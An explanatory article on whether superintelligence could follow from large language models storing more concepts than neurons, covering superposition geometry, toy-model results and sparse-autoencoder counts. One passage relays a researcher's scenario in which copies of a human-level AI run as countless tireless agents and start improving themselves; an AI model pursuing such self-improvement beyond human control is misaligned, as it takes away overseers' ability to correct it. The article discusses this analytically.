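# Whether superintelligence will emerge from the number of concepts large AI models hold

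## The argument from stored concepts to superintelligence

Large language models are neural networks, programs that learn to predict text by adjusting billions of internal numbers. Many researchers who study the insides of these networks think that a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. According to one argument, if this is true and networks represent still more concepts as they grow, then a large enough network might hold enough concepts to outdo people at nearly everything. Whether that follows depends on which neurons one counts and on what a network can do with the concepts it holds.

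### Neurons, layers and features

A neuron is one unit of a network, and it outputs a single number for each input. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training, mostly the strengths of connections. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, changes it and passes it on. This list is called the internal state, and its length is the network's width, or number of dimensions. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every layer has an attention block, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward block, which works on each word separately. When people refer to a language model's "neurons", they usually mean the units in its feed-forward blocks.

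A concept can be anything a model can distinguish and use, from a letter pattern to an abstract idea. Its technical counterpart is a feature, which most researchers take to be a direction in the model's internal state, meaning a fixed mixture of many of the numbers that make up that state.

Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *How might LLMs store facts*, use the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball to show how these parts work. They suppose that the state has one direction for the first name Michael and another for the surname Jordan. A neuron measures how far the state points along each, adds the two results and subtracts one. The full name gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while "Michael Phelps" gives 0. A clipping step turns negative values into zero, so the neuron is active only for Michael Jordan, and its outgoing connections then add a direction for basketball to the state. Most real neurons that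 researchers examine, however, respond to several things that seem unrelated. These are called polysemantic neurons.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In the smallest case, one number represents two concepts. Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, uses the example of Italy and Japan in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, because a text rarely concerns both at once. The number could be +1 when the text is about Italy, −1 when it is about Japan and 0 when it is about neither. Reading positive values as Italy and negative values as Japan then recovers both concepts from a single dimension. This fails only when a text is about both, because the two values cancel to 0, the same value as for neither.

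*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the error this arrangement causes. Suppose each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs. Both then appear together in one input out of 10,000, whereas a layer that kept Italy and dropped Japan would miss Japan in one input out of 100. On the paper's measure, total error is fifty times lower when the two concepts share the number. The advantage vanishes once each concept appears in half of all inputs. Sharing therefore relies on sparsity, the condition that only a few of all possible features are active at a time, and it causes some interference, the error that other active features cause in reading any one of them.

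Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, one on each of two neurons. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions still do not overlap and no information is lost. Evidence for superposition therefore has to show that the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues first demonstrated superposition clearly in small artificial networks, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), but they thought it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. Researchers still argue about how much superposition explains of what happens inside trained language models.

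### Which neurons the concepts outnumber

*Toy Models of Superposition* compares the number of features with the number of dimensions. Other writers compare the number of concepts with the number of neurons. For example, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review by Bereska and Gavves, lists "more concepts than neurons" among the assumptions of the toy model. These comparisons are equivalent in a toy network, where each unit of the hidden layer is one of its dimensions, but not in a language model.

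GPT-3, which OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. Each layer's feed-forward block has four times as many neurons as the width, or 49,152, and the 96 blocks together have about 4.7 million. Suppose, for illustration, that someone found 100,000 distinct features in one layer of such a model. Whether that layer holds "more concepts than neurons" depends on which count is used, because 100,000 is more than the width or the number of neurons in one block but far less than the number in all 96 blocks.

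| What one counts in GPT-3 | Number | How 100,000 features compare |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions of the internal state | 12,288 | about 8 times as many |
| Neurons in one feed-forward block | 49,152 | about twice as many |
| Neurons in all 96 blocks | 4,718,592 | about 2% as many |
| Parameters | 175 billion | fewer than one per million |

The theory of superposition concerns the first two lines. People also use whole-network counts. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 inspect all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Applying the claim about a layer to the whole network overstates it by a factor of 96 for GPT-3. Adding up the features of all the layers would not give a correct total either, because each block adds its output to the state it receives. A direction written early can still be present many layers later, and a simple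 sum would count it each time.

Even specialists mix up these counts in conversation. Trenton Bricken, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (2024) that a model learns to pack in more features of the world "than it has parameters". On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Olah treated the number of parameters as a probable upper bound on the number of concepts, since a network needs connections to link them. Taken literally, the two statements conflict, and the toy-model result supports only the claim that a model can represent more features than it has dimensions.

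"Capacity" is no more precise, since Shi and colleagues separate seven quantities that go by that name. One is the number of directions, another is the width needed to read features back accurately, and another is the number of functions a layer can compute. A large value for one does not guarantee a large value for the others.

### Five premises

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social ability and wisdom among these fields, as well as creative work in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* similarly describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and philosophers still use the term in this sense, as in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Because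 the definition requires breadth, Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but perform far worse than a single brain in many fields. Hector Zenil of King's College London, interviewed in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), uses a narrower definition, a system that is flawless at abstracting the key features of data and at predicting whatever is predictable.

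With Bostrom's definition in place, the argument runs like this:

1. Models store more concepts than they have neurons.
2. The store grows with scale, and it exceeds or will exceed the store of any person.
3. A larger store improves performance.
4. Models can compute with the concepts they store and combine them.
5. Enough of this exceeds human ability in virtually every domain.

Therefore, a large enough model will be superintelligent.

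Premise 1 is superposition, and it is still ambiguous about neurons. Premise 2 makes two claims, one about growth and one comparing models with people. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton supports the second claim. Fortune (2023) reported him as saying that GPT-4 knows "hundreds of times more" than any single human, with far fewer connections than a brain has.

The explanations offered for premise 3 are tentative. Sanderson and Sun write that room for many more ideas than dimensions "might explain" why performance improves so well with size. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) uses a toy model based on the same idea to study why loss, the prediction error that training reduces, falls as models grow. Bricken suggested to Patel that a bigger model has less interference and therefore cleaner representations, but called this a "very naive take". This mechanism is slightly different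 from storing more concepts, because reading the same concepts with less noise could also improve performance.

Premise 4 moves from storing concepts to computing with them. Olah raised the possibility that computation also happens in superposition, so that a network would be a projection of a much larger and sparser one. The Astral Codex Ten post describes this as a small AI simulating a bigger AI. It adds that noise and interference increase with the number of simulated neurons each real neuron represents, which is why no network simulates an infinitely powerful one.

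Premise 5 has the least support. The first four premises don't establish how many stored concepts, or combinations of them, would be enough for a model to do better work than the best people. A model could improve as premises 3 and 4 describe but level off below human experts in some fields, or it could surpass them in mathematics and stay behind in other fields.

The argument also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that a network of a size people could build has room for all the concepts a superintelligence would use, so storage would not prevent superintelligence. This requires little more than premise 1 and the part of premise 2 about growth. The strong version is that increasing the number of concepts will produce superintelligence, which requires all five premises to hold at sizes nobody has yet trained. Evidence for the weak version can even count against the strong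 one. Olah guessed that networks pack concepts so well that packing is probably not the limiting factor. If networks already have plenty of room, something else is limiting them, and adding more room is unlikely to provide it.

### Who has made the argument

Nobody seems to have published the argument in this form. The five premises are reconstructed from claims that different people have made for different purposes.

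Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, comes closest to making this argument, in the same episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. When Fridman asked why bigger networks are more intelligent, Amodei answered that language has a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones. A tiny network learns that a sentence has a verb and a noun. A larger one writes sensible sentences but poor paragraphs, and with each increase in capacity, networks learn rarer and more complex patterns. Asked where this stops, Amodei expected no ceiling below the human level and "a lot of room at the top", especially in biology, where each specialist understands only a small part. In other areas, such as settling conflicts between people, Amodei thought the ceiling might be close to what humans already manage.

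This explanation covers much of premises 2, 3 and 5. It doesn't need premise 1, since the network could store the patterns in any format, overlapping or not. Amodei also called the long-tail idea "pure speculation", and in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast he described the same explanation as waving his hands. He didn't credit size alone, either. He compared networks, data and training time to three ingredients in a chemical reaction, which stops if one of them runs out. That comparison is a problem for the strong version, because the large models cited as evidence also had more data and more computation, and their better results do not show whether size, data or computation caused the improvement.

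Zenil describes a "deep-learning school" which holds that general intelligence requires only pattern matching and more data. He told Nautilus that this school had turned out to be more right than he first believed. The school's claim is about data and general intelligence, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

An older argument takes a similar form. In 1998 Bostrom estimated the processing power of the brain from about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and got an upper figure of roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. A calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, based on the retina, gave 10<sup>14</sup>. Bostrom then extrapolated the growth of computing and estimated that sufficient hardware would arrive between 2004 and 2024. But he wrote that superintelligence "requires software as well as hardware", and for a machine modelled on the brain he listed learning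 rules, a suitable initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input. This is the weak version of the argument, in which capacity removes only one of several obstacles, but Bostrom also specifies what else is needed.

### Bricken and Patel on association

The 2024 conversation among Patel, Bricken and Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, bears directly on premises 4 and 5. Patel asked where in a model reasoning happens, as opposed to the storage of raw information. Bricken replied that most intelligence is pattern matching, and that a hierarchy of associative memories can do much of it. An associative memory takes a partial or noisy cue and returns the best match. It can also return a pointer to something else, as when a person reciting the alphabet uses A to get B and B to get C. Chains of simple associations support more abstract ones, such as everything a wedding ring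 stands for. Bricken took this idea seriously because his own research had found that attention in transformers closely approximates an associative memory algorithm from the 1980s, whose circuit resembles one in the cerebellum.

Patel brought up Sherlock Holmes, who gets from a tattoo to a culprit by a series of deductions. Bricken thought that this too was association at a higher level, helped by a long working memory in which each step shapes the next query. Patel later asked what a reasoning circuit looks like, and Bricken offered the induction head, a small mechanism that finds an earlier "Mr." in the text and copies the name that followed it. Patel objected that this is not reasoning, and Bricken answered that reasoning comes from chaining many such circuits together. Premise 4 depends on whether chains of retrieval add up to the kind of thinking that solves new problems, and neither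 of them had a measurement to settle that.

Well before the exchange about circuits, Patel had returned to the Holmes example and asked whether people should worry less about superintelligence if intelligence consists entirely of associations. A superintelligent machine, Patel suggested, would still have to find its associations as humans do, and could not work out all the laws of physics from a single frame of the world.

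Bricken called this legitimate and agreed that the machines would still need to learn associations. He said the worry is that once human-level general intelligence exists in silicon, someone can copy it into hundreds of thousands of agents that never sleep and have very long contexts (the stretch of text a model can take into account at once), and these agents can start to improve themselves. Patel replied that if intelligence is association, self-improvement only means getting better at association. Bricken then brought up meta-learning, or learning how to learn. A person who picks up a new video game or textbook already has skills that help them learn the new associations faster, and a model might likewise acquire general features that apply in new circumstances. Douglas named computing power as an important constraint on how fast self-improvement could go.

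*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's 2014 book, distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence does what a human does but faster, collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and quality superintelligence manages intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice. Patel was asking about quality superintelligence, but Bricken's army of copies is the collective kind. A hundred thousand copies of one model start out with exactly the concepts that a single copy has, so this route to superhuman ability does not depend on how many features fit into a layer. Only the part of the reply about general features concerns the concepts a model stores, and those features are useful because they carry over to new problems, which a count of features does not measure.

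## How a layer can hold more concepts than it has neurons

Premise 1 depends on the geometry of a layer's internal state, which is the sum of the directions of all active features, each scaled by how strongly its feature is active. The number of features the layer can hold depends on how many directions fit into its dimensions without overlapping much, and on whether later layers can recover the individual directions from the sum.

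### Two features in one dimension

In the example of Italy (+1) and Japan (−1), a later layer has to read both concepts back from one number. The simplest method is a linear reading, which multiplies the number by a fixed factor and adds a constant. If each concept appears independently in 1% of texts, the best linear estimate for Italy is half the stored number plus 0.01. This gives 0.51 for a text about Italy, where the right answer is 1, and −0.49 for a text about Japan, where the right answer is 0. Shi and colleagues calculate that a linear reading captures only half of the variance of each concept, however rare the concepts are.

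Clipping, which engineers call a ReLU (rectified linear unit), does much better. One ReLU applied to the stored number recovers the Italy concept, and a second, applied to the number with its sign reversed, recovers the Japan concept. Only texts about both countries cause errors. When each concept appears in 1% of texts, this method captures about 99% of the variance, and the share approaches 100% as the concepts become rarer.

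Whether one dimension holds two usable concepts depends on how the network reads them. A researcher who looks for a concept with a linear test can therefore get a poor score even though the network has the concept and can use it.

### Three features in a plane

Two dimensions can hold three features, with their directions 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of colours. Red, green and blue each get a direction in a plane, and any colour is a sum of the three directions, weighted by how much red, green and blue it contains.

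The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones, −½ for directions 120 degrees apart and −1 for opposite ones. To read red, one measures how far the state points along the red direction, then applies a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero.

Pure red gives readings of 1 for red and −½ for both green and blue. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the output is exactly right, as it is for a darker red. Red and green together at full strength give ½ for red, ½ for green and −1 for blue, so the output has the right two colours but at half their strength. If red is at full strength and green is only at 0.3, the reading for green is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which the ReLU also sets to zero.

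A better readout could fix these last two errors, because each point in the plane corresponds to only one colour as long as colours contain at most two of the three components. A colour that contains all three shares its point with another colour, and no readout can tell the two apart. White contains equal amounts of red, green and blue, which cancel to zero, so it lands on the same point as black. A salmon pink made of full red and two-thirds each of green and blue lands on the same point as a dark red at one-third strength.

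### How many directions are nearly perpendicular

Could a better arrangement of the three directions reduce the overlap? It could not, because of the Welch bound. For n directions in d dimensions, with n greater than d, the largest overlap (ignoring its sign) is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For three directions in two dimensions this is ½, exactly the overlap at 120 degrees.

The bound follows from a short calculation. The overlaps form a table with n rows and n columns, with ones on the diagonal, where each direction is compared with itself. Because the directions lie in d dimensions, the table has at most d nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches space along its main axes), and these add up to n. The squares of the entries have the same sum as the squares of the eigenvalues. This sum is smallest when the d eigenvalues are equal, which makes it n²/d. Subtracting the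 n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − d)/d for the n(n − 1) other entries. The average squared overlap is therefore at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)), and the largest cannot be below the average.

When features far outnumber dimensions, the bound is close to 1/√d and hardly changes as more features are added. It therefore guarantees some interference but doesn't determine how many features fit. The answer comes from a 1984 result by William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss. They showed that one can map any set of points into far fewer dimensions while nearly preserving the distances between them, and that the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of points. A million perpendicular directions can therefore stay almost perpendicular in a space with far fewer than a million dimensions.

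*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a simple proof using random directions. A coin flip sets each of a direction's d coordinates to either +1/√d or −1/√d. The overlap between two such directions is the average of d coin flips, counted as +1 or −1, which is rarely far from zero when d is large. The chance that the size of this overlap exceeds some limit μ is at most 2e<sup>−dμ²/2</sup>. Among n directions there are about n²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds the limit is at most n²e<sup>−dμ²/2</sup>. This is less than one when n is below e<sup>dμ²/4</sup>, so some arrangement of n directions keeps every overlap within the limit.

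The width appears in the exponent, so doubling it squares the number of directions. For overlaps of at most 0.1, the formula allows about 20 trillion directions at a width of 12,288 and about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> at twice that width. The precision of the numbers in the state separately limits how many bits it can hold, but a shortage of nearly perpendicular directions will not stop a large model from storing more concepts.

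### A million features at the width of GPT-3

If a million directions are chosen at random in a space with GPT-3's width of 12,288, their typical overlap (the root mean square) is 1/√12,288, or about 0.009. The Welch bound for these numbers is also about 0.009, so even an ideal arrangement would hardly reduce the typical overlap. By the formula above, there is a more than 90% chance that the largest overlap among the 500 billion pairs is below 0.07, which would put even the closest pair at least about 86 degrees apart.

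Suppose a later layer counts a feature as active when its reading exceeds 0.5. A single active feature of strength 1 raises the reading of its closest neighbour to at most 0.07, well below that threshold. But when many features are active, their overlaps with an inactive feature add up. Its reading is then a sum of many small positive and negative numbers, and could exceed 0.5 by chance.

*High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) gives the size of this error. With k active features of strength 1, each contributes a variance of 1/d, so the sum has a variance of k/d and roughly follows a normal distribution. For 100 active features, the standard deviation is √(100/12,288), or 0.090, which puts the threshold 5.54 standard deviations above zero. A normally distributed value exceeds that about 1.5 times in 100 million. With a million inactive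 features, that makes about 0.015 false detections per input, or one every 67 inputs.

With 1,000 active features, the standard deviation is 0.285, so the threshold is only 1.75 standard deviations away. About 4% of the inactive features pass it, causing about 40,000 false detections on every input. The noise can also push an active feature below the threshold, so the layer misses it.

| Active features | Standard deviation of the interference | False detections per input | Missed features per input |
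|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.015 | almost none |
| 200 | 0.128 | 44 | 0.009 |
| 500 | 0.202 | 6,600 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 0.285 | 40,000 | 40 |

With 1,000 active features, the layer still detects 960 of them, but only about one detection in 42 is correct. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would cut false detections to about 800, but the layer would then miss more than a third of the active features.

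The same formula shows how much wider a layer must be to handle more features. To store a billion features instead of a million, with 100 active at a time and the same 0.015 false detections per input, the layer would need a width of about 17,700, or 44% more. If it stored about a million features but had 1,000 active at a time instead of 100, it would need about ten times the width to keep the error rate per feature the same. The required width therefore depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many are stored, and an argument that counts only stored concepts leaves out the larger factor.

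The example makes strong assumptions, such as random directions and active features of equal strength. Interference would obscure weak features sooner. Vompa tested the normal approximation in simulations with widths of 64 to 512, up to 4,096 features and up to 24 active at once. The approximation closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare. But Vompa calls the connection to language models speculative, because their feature directions may not be spread out evenly.

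### What it takes to read every combination

The figures above are for typical inputs, where the active features are a random selection. Garg and colleagues study a stricter case, in which one fixed linear map must read every feature to within a set margin for every possible selection of k active features. They prove that this requires a width nearly proportional to k², and that a width proportional to k² log n is enough.

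The square comes from the worst case, where all k active features overlap an inactive one with the same sign and nothing cancels. To keep the total within the margin, each overlap must then be smaller than the margin divided by k, so doubling k halves the overlap allowed. Overlaps shrink only with the square root of the width, so halving them takes four times the width.

Proving that no choice of directions avoids this takes more work. Garg and colleagues show that if the layer is too narrow, every large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes. Some feature must then have at least 2k others interfering with it, and at least k of these push its reading the same way. An input with exactly those k features active gives a wrong reading of the first feature.

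In the example with a million random directions, about 13 well-chosen features can push a given inactive feature over the threshold of 0.5, although a random 100 almost never do. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap for a readout that adds a constant to each reading and then applies a ReLU. It can identify up to the order of d/log n active features with high probability if they are random, but only up to the order of √d if it has to work for every selection. They also give an exact limit for the most evenly spread arrangements mathematically possible. For a million features at a width of 12,288, this limit is 56 active features, if such an arrangement exists at that size.

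Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant and a ReLU to the linear map doesn't remove the quadratic width requirement; the layer must still be almost as wide as before. The ReLU helped with Italy and Japan because texts about both are rare, but a guarantee for every combination must hold for rare ones too.

A more elaborate readout reduces the number of neurons needed. Sparse optimisation picks, from all the combinations of features that would produce the observed state, the one with the smallest total strength. Work in the 2000s on compressed sensing, a field that reconstructs signals from few measurements, showed that this method exactly recovers every combination of k active features out of n at a width proportional to k log(n/k). Doubling the number of active features then roughly doubles the required width, whereas a linear map would need about four times its previous width.

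However, sparse optimisation usually takes many rounds of calculation, while a neuron computes one weighted sum and clips it. According to Vompa, transformers can carry out such rounds over several layers. This would let them pack features more densely than linear tests can detect, but nobody knows how much language models do this.

Garg and colleagues also point out that the next layer can take only as many linear readings as it has neurons. A feed-forward block in GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons, so if its state held a million features, the block could not read each one separately. The researchers see this as a sign that layers do more than pick out individual features.

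### What small networks learn

The geometry shows that superposition is possible, but not that training produces it. *Toy Models of Superposition* tested this in 2022 on networks small enough to inspect completely.

The inputs were artificial lists of numbers, with each number standing for one feature. Each number was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1, so the researchers could control how sparse the features were. The network compressed the list into fewer dimensions by adding up the directions of the active features. It then reconstructed each feature by reading along that feature's direction, adding a constant called a bias and applying a ReLU. Training adjusted the directions and biases to reduce the squared error, weighted by the importance the researchers gave each feature.

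In one experiment the network had 20 features and 5 dimensions. A version without the ReLU kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, no matter how sparse they were. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored additional ones in superposition. This began with the less important features, which it arranged in opposite pairs like Italy and Japan, and gradually spread to the most important ones.

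These patterns result from the ReLU, which clips negative values to zero. When only one feature is active, a negative overlap causes no error, so the network tends to learn negative overlaps rather than positive ones. The network also learns a negative bias, which pushes small positive overlaps below zero. This bias weakens the readings of active features too, and the network offsets that by learning longer directions for them.

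To see when a feature ends up in superposition, the researchers trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second. The network always ignored the second feature, gave it the whole dimension, or stored it opposite the first. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, and the paper calls the shifts across them phase changes, like the change from ice to water. Calculating the error of each arrangement directly gave the same boundaries.

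Larger cases produced regular shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the researchers calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself. For directions of length one, this is 1 divided by the sum of the squared overlaps with all features, including the feature itself. A feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = ½, and one in a triangle gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The measured values clustered at such fractions:

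| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share of a dimension per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | ¾ |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | ⅔ |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | ½ |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | ⅖ |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | ⅜ |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel each other would spread out on a sphere. A network with many dimensions splits those dimensions into small groups at right angles to each other and forms one shape in each group, so features in different groups do not interfere.

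Features in real text are not independent, so the researchers also tested features that tend to occur together. When there was room, the network put these at right angles, so that they did not interfere with each other. With less room it put them side by side, and with even less it merged them into one. Features that never occurred together tended to get opposing directions. Trained networks can reduce interference below what random directions would give by keeping apart the features most often active together.

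### What later theory has changed

The paper warned that the regular shapes seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be partly a quirk of the toy model. Later work by Shi and colleagues supports the warning. They report that a different measure of error favours one large block of overlapping features over many small shapes, and that correlated features can form clusters and rings.

*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied the same toy model with far more features and dimensions, where a statistical pattern replaces the shapes. The experiments used 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which 50 were active on average. Narrow networks represented one group of features with directions of similar length and did not represent the rest, although nothing distinguished the two groups beforehand. Even these networks represented more features than they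 had dimensions. As the width increased, the networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all of them.

The critical width grows in proportion to E log(n/E), where E is the average number of active features and n is the total number. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this expression is about 265, and the actual width differs from it by a constant factor. Sparse optimisation has a formula of the same form, and in both cases the width depends far more on the number of active features than on the number stored.

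Well below the critical width, most of the error comes from the ignored features. This error is proportional to the number of active features and depends little on the width. Well above the critical width, the error comes from interference, which grows roughly with the square of the number of active features but falls in inverse proportion to the width.

Guo and colleagues also made some features more frequent than others, as in language. The network then represented the most frequent features first and had to be wider to include the rarest. This resembles Amodei's guess that bigger networks pick up rarer patterns, but the toy network only has to copy its input, so the result shows which features the network stores, not what a model could do with them.

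Researchers built the features into all of these networks, so they can count the features, measure the overlaps and check every reading against the right answer. No one has a list of features for a trained language model, so researchers have to estimate them from its internal states before they can say how many concepts it holds.

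## How many concepts have been found in trained models

Most estimates of how many concepts a trained model holds come from sparse autoencoders, which are separate, much simpler networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In 2024 Anthropic used one to produce a list of about 34 million directions for a single layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Whether that number counts the model's concepts depends on what determines the list's length. Since October 2026 there has also been a dispute about whether researchers needed such lists at all, or whether single neurons are easier to understand than most of them believed.

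### How a sparse autoencoder builds its list

Researchers run a large amount of text through a model and record the internal state of one layer at each token, which is a word or part of a word. For every recorded state, the autoencoder gives each item on its list a strength. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the state, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, so most items get a strength of zero. It then multiplies each item's direction by its strength and adds up the results to reconstruct the state. Training adjusts the directions, weights and constants to minimise

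squared error of the reconstruction + λ × sum of the strengths.

The first term favours accuracy and the second favours using few items. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much accuracy they give up for a sparser sum, and they also choose the number of items in the list.

The autoencoder learns its list of items without being given any concepts in advance. After training, people or another language model read the texts in which an item is strongest and describe what those texts have in common. If a layer's state is a sum of a few overlapping feature directions, the items should match the model's own features.

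Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used an autoencoder to find features rather than stronger mathematical methods, partly because those methods might recover features that the model cannot access. An autoencoder is built much like a feed-forward block, so the model could probably extract the same features from its state.

### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

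Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic studied a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activity. The smallest learned 512 features and the largest 131,072, or 256 per neuron. They focused on an autoencoder with 4,096 features and argued that its typical feature was interpretable, unlike the typical neuron.

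The following year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They made three lists and called an item dead if it stayed at zero throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Items on the list | Share dead | Items left |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
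| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The longest list is 32 times as long as the shortest but has only about 11 times as many working items. Some dead items could stand for very rare concepts, since an item that is active on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of never being active in a sample of that size. But Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead items.

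Many of the working items seemed to represent recognizable concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to sarcasm or to errors in code. When the researchers changed an item's strength, the model's output often changed to match. On average, fewer than 300 items were active per token, which fits the sparsity that superposition requires.

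The lists were also incomplete. Reconstructions from them left up to 35% of the variance in the model's states unexplained. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London when asked, but the longest list had items for only about 60% of them. Concepts that were more common in text were more likely to have their own item. A list with N working items became more likely than not to include a concept when the concept occurred about once in every N tokens. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a list with about a billion working items.

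Anthropic didn't publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't compare these numbers with its width or neuron count. But 11.7 million is far more than the width of any language model whose size is public. If each working item were a separate feature of the model, that layer would certainly use superposition.

### Why the length of a list does not count concepts

The list lengths in both studies are powers of two, such as 2<sup>20</sup> and 2<sup>25</sup>, because people picked them before training began. Templeton and colleagues based their choice on how much computing power they had available. They found that the best list length grew as a power of the amount of computing used, so a team with more computing power would make a longer list from the same model.

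Longer lists also split single items from shorter lists into several. Bricken and colleagues' list of 512 items had one for base64, a format that writes data as strings of letters and digits. Their list of 4,096 had three: one for the digits, one for the letters and one for strings that encode ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco item on the shortest list corresponded to two on the middle list and eleven on the longest. These finer distinctions may well be real, but the method doesn't show where the splitting should stop.

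Splitting can produce more items than dimensions even when a model has no superposition. Suppose a layer represents ten colours and ten shapes with 20 perpendicular directions, and every input shows one coloured shape. A list of 20 items reconstructs each state exactly, using one colour and one shape at strength 1, for a total strength of 2. A list of 100 items, one for each combination such as "red square", does the same with a single item of strength √2, or about 1.41. The penalty on strength therefore favours the longer list whenever there is room for it. A researcher would find 100 interpretable directions in a 20-dimensional space, although the layer uses only 20 perpendicular ones.

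*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that methods of this kind can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition. It describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis rather than an established fact. A long list of interpretable features cannot show whether a model uses superposition, because these methods would produce one either way.

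Curved shapes cause a similar problem. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which an autoencoder can only describe with straight directions. According to Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, each item in the autoencoder's list then describes only part of the curve. One concept, the position in the week, can take up seven items or many more, depending on the length of the list.

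Repeating the procedure doesn't reliably give the same list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. Only about 30% of the roughly 131,000 features listed for Meta's Llama 3 8B were shared across runs. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* adds that different teams mapping the same model reported different results. Each run might be drawing a different sample from a much larger set of real features, in which case the true count is higher than any one list shows. Or the runs might be dividing the same material in different ways, in which case there is no single count to find.

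The most serious doubts come from control experiments. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, 2025) applied the method to language models whose parameters were still random, meaning the models had learned nothing from text. The items they found scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as items from trained models. One likely reason is that text is already structured, and even a random network preserves some of that structure. An item that responds to Korean may show only that Korean words differ from others before the model processes them.

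Shi and colleagues describe another control, by Korznikov and colleagues (2026), which used a trained model but barely let the autoencoder's directions move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests, so a good score is weak evidence that the directions belong to the model. Researchers can also read a feature from a model's state when the model doesn't use it.

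Of these faults, splitting and curved shapes inflate the count, while leaving out rare concepts and the unexplained variance reduces it. The 11.7 million items are therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of concepts in that layer. The work on Claude 3 Sonnet does establish that some abstract concepts correspond to directions that researchers can find and use to change the model's behaviour.

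It may be a mistake to expect a complete list of a model's concepts. In a personal post, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team questioned the idea that a large enough catalogue of features would describe everything a model computes. The author later thought the post should have been more confident, with "is wrong" in the title instead of "could be wrong".

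### Cammarata's case for neurons

Anthropic's researchers turned to lists of directions because neurons looked too mixed to interpret. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, now thinks this was a misreading. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which Goodfire published on 15 October 2026, he argues that most neurons in modern models have one main job. Cammarata had helped spread the earlier view that neurons are mixed. He co-wrote a 2020 paper on neurons in image models and then started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

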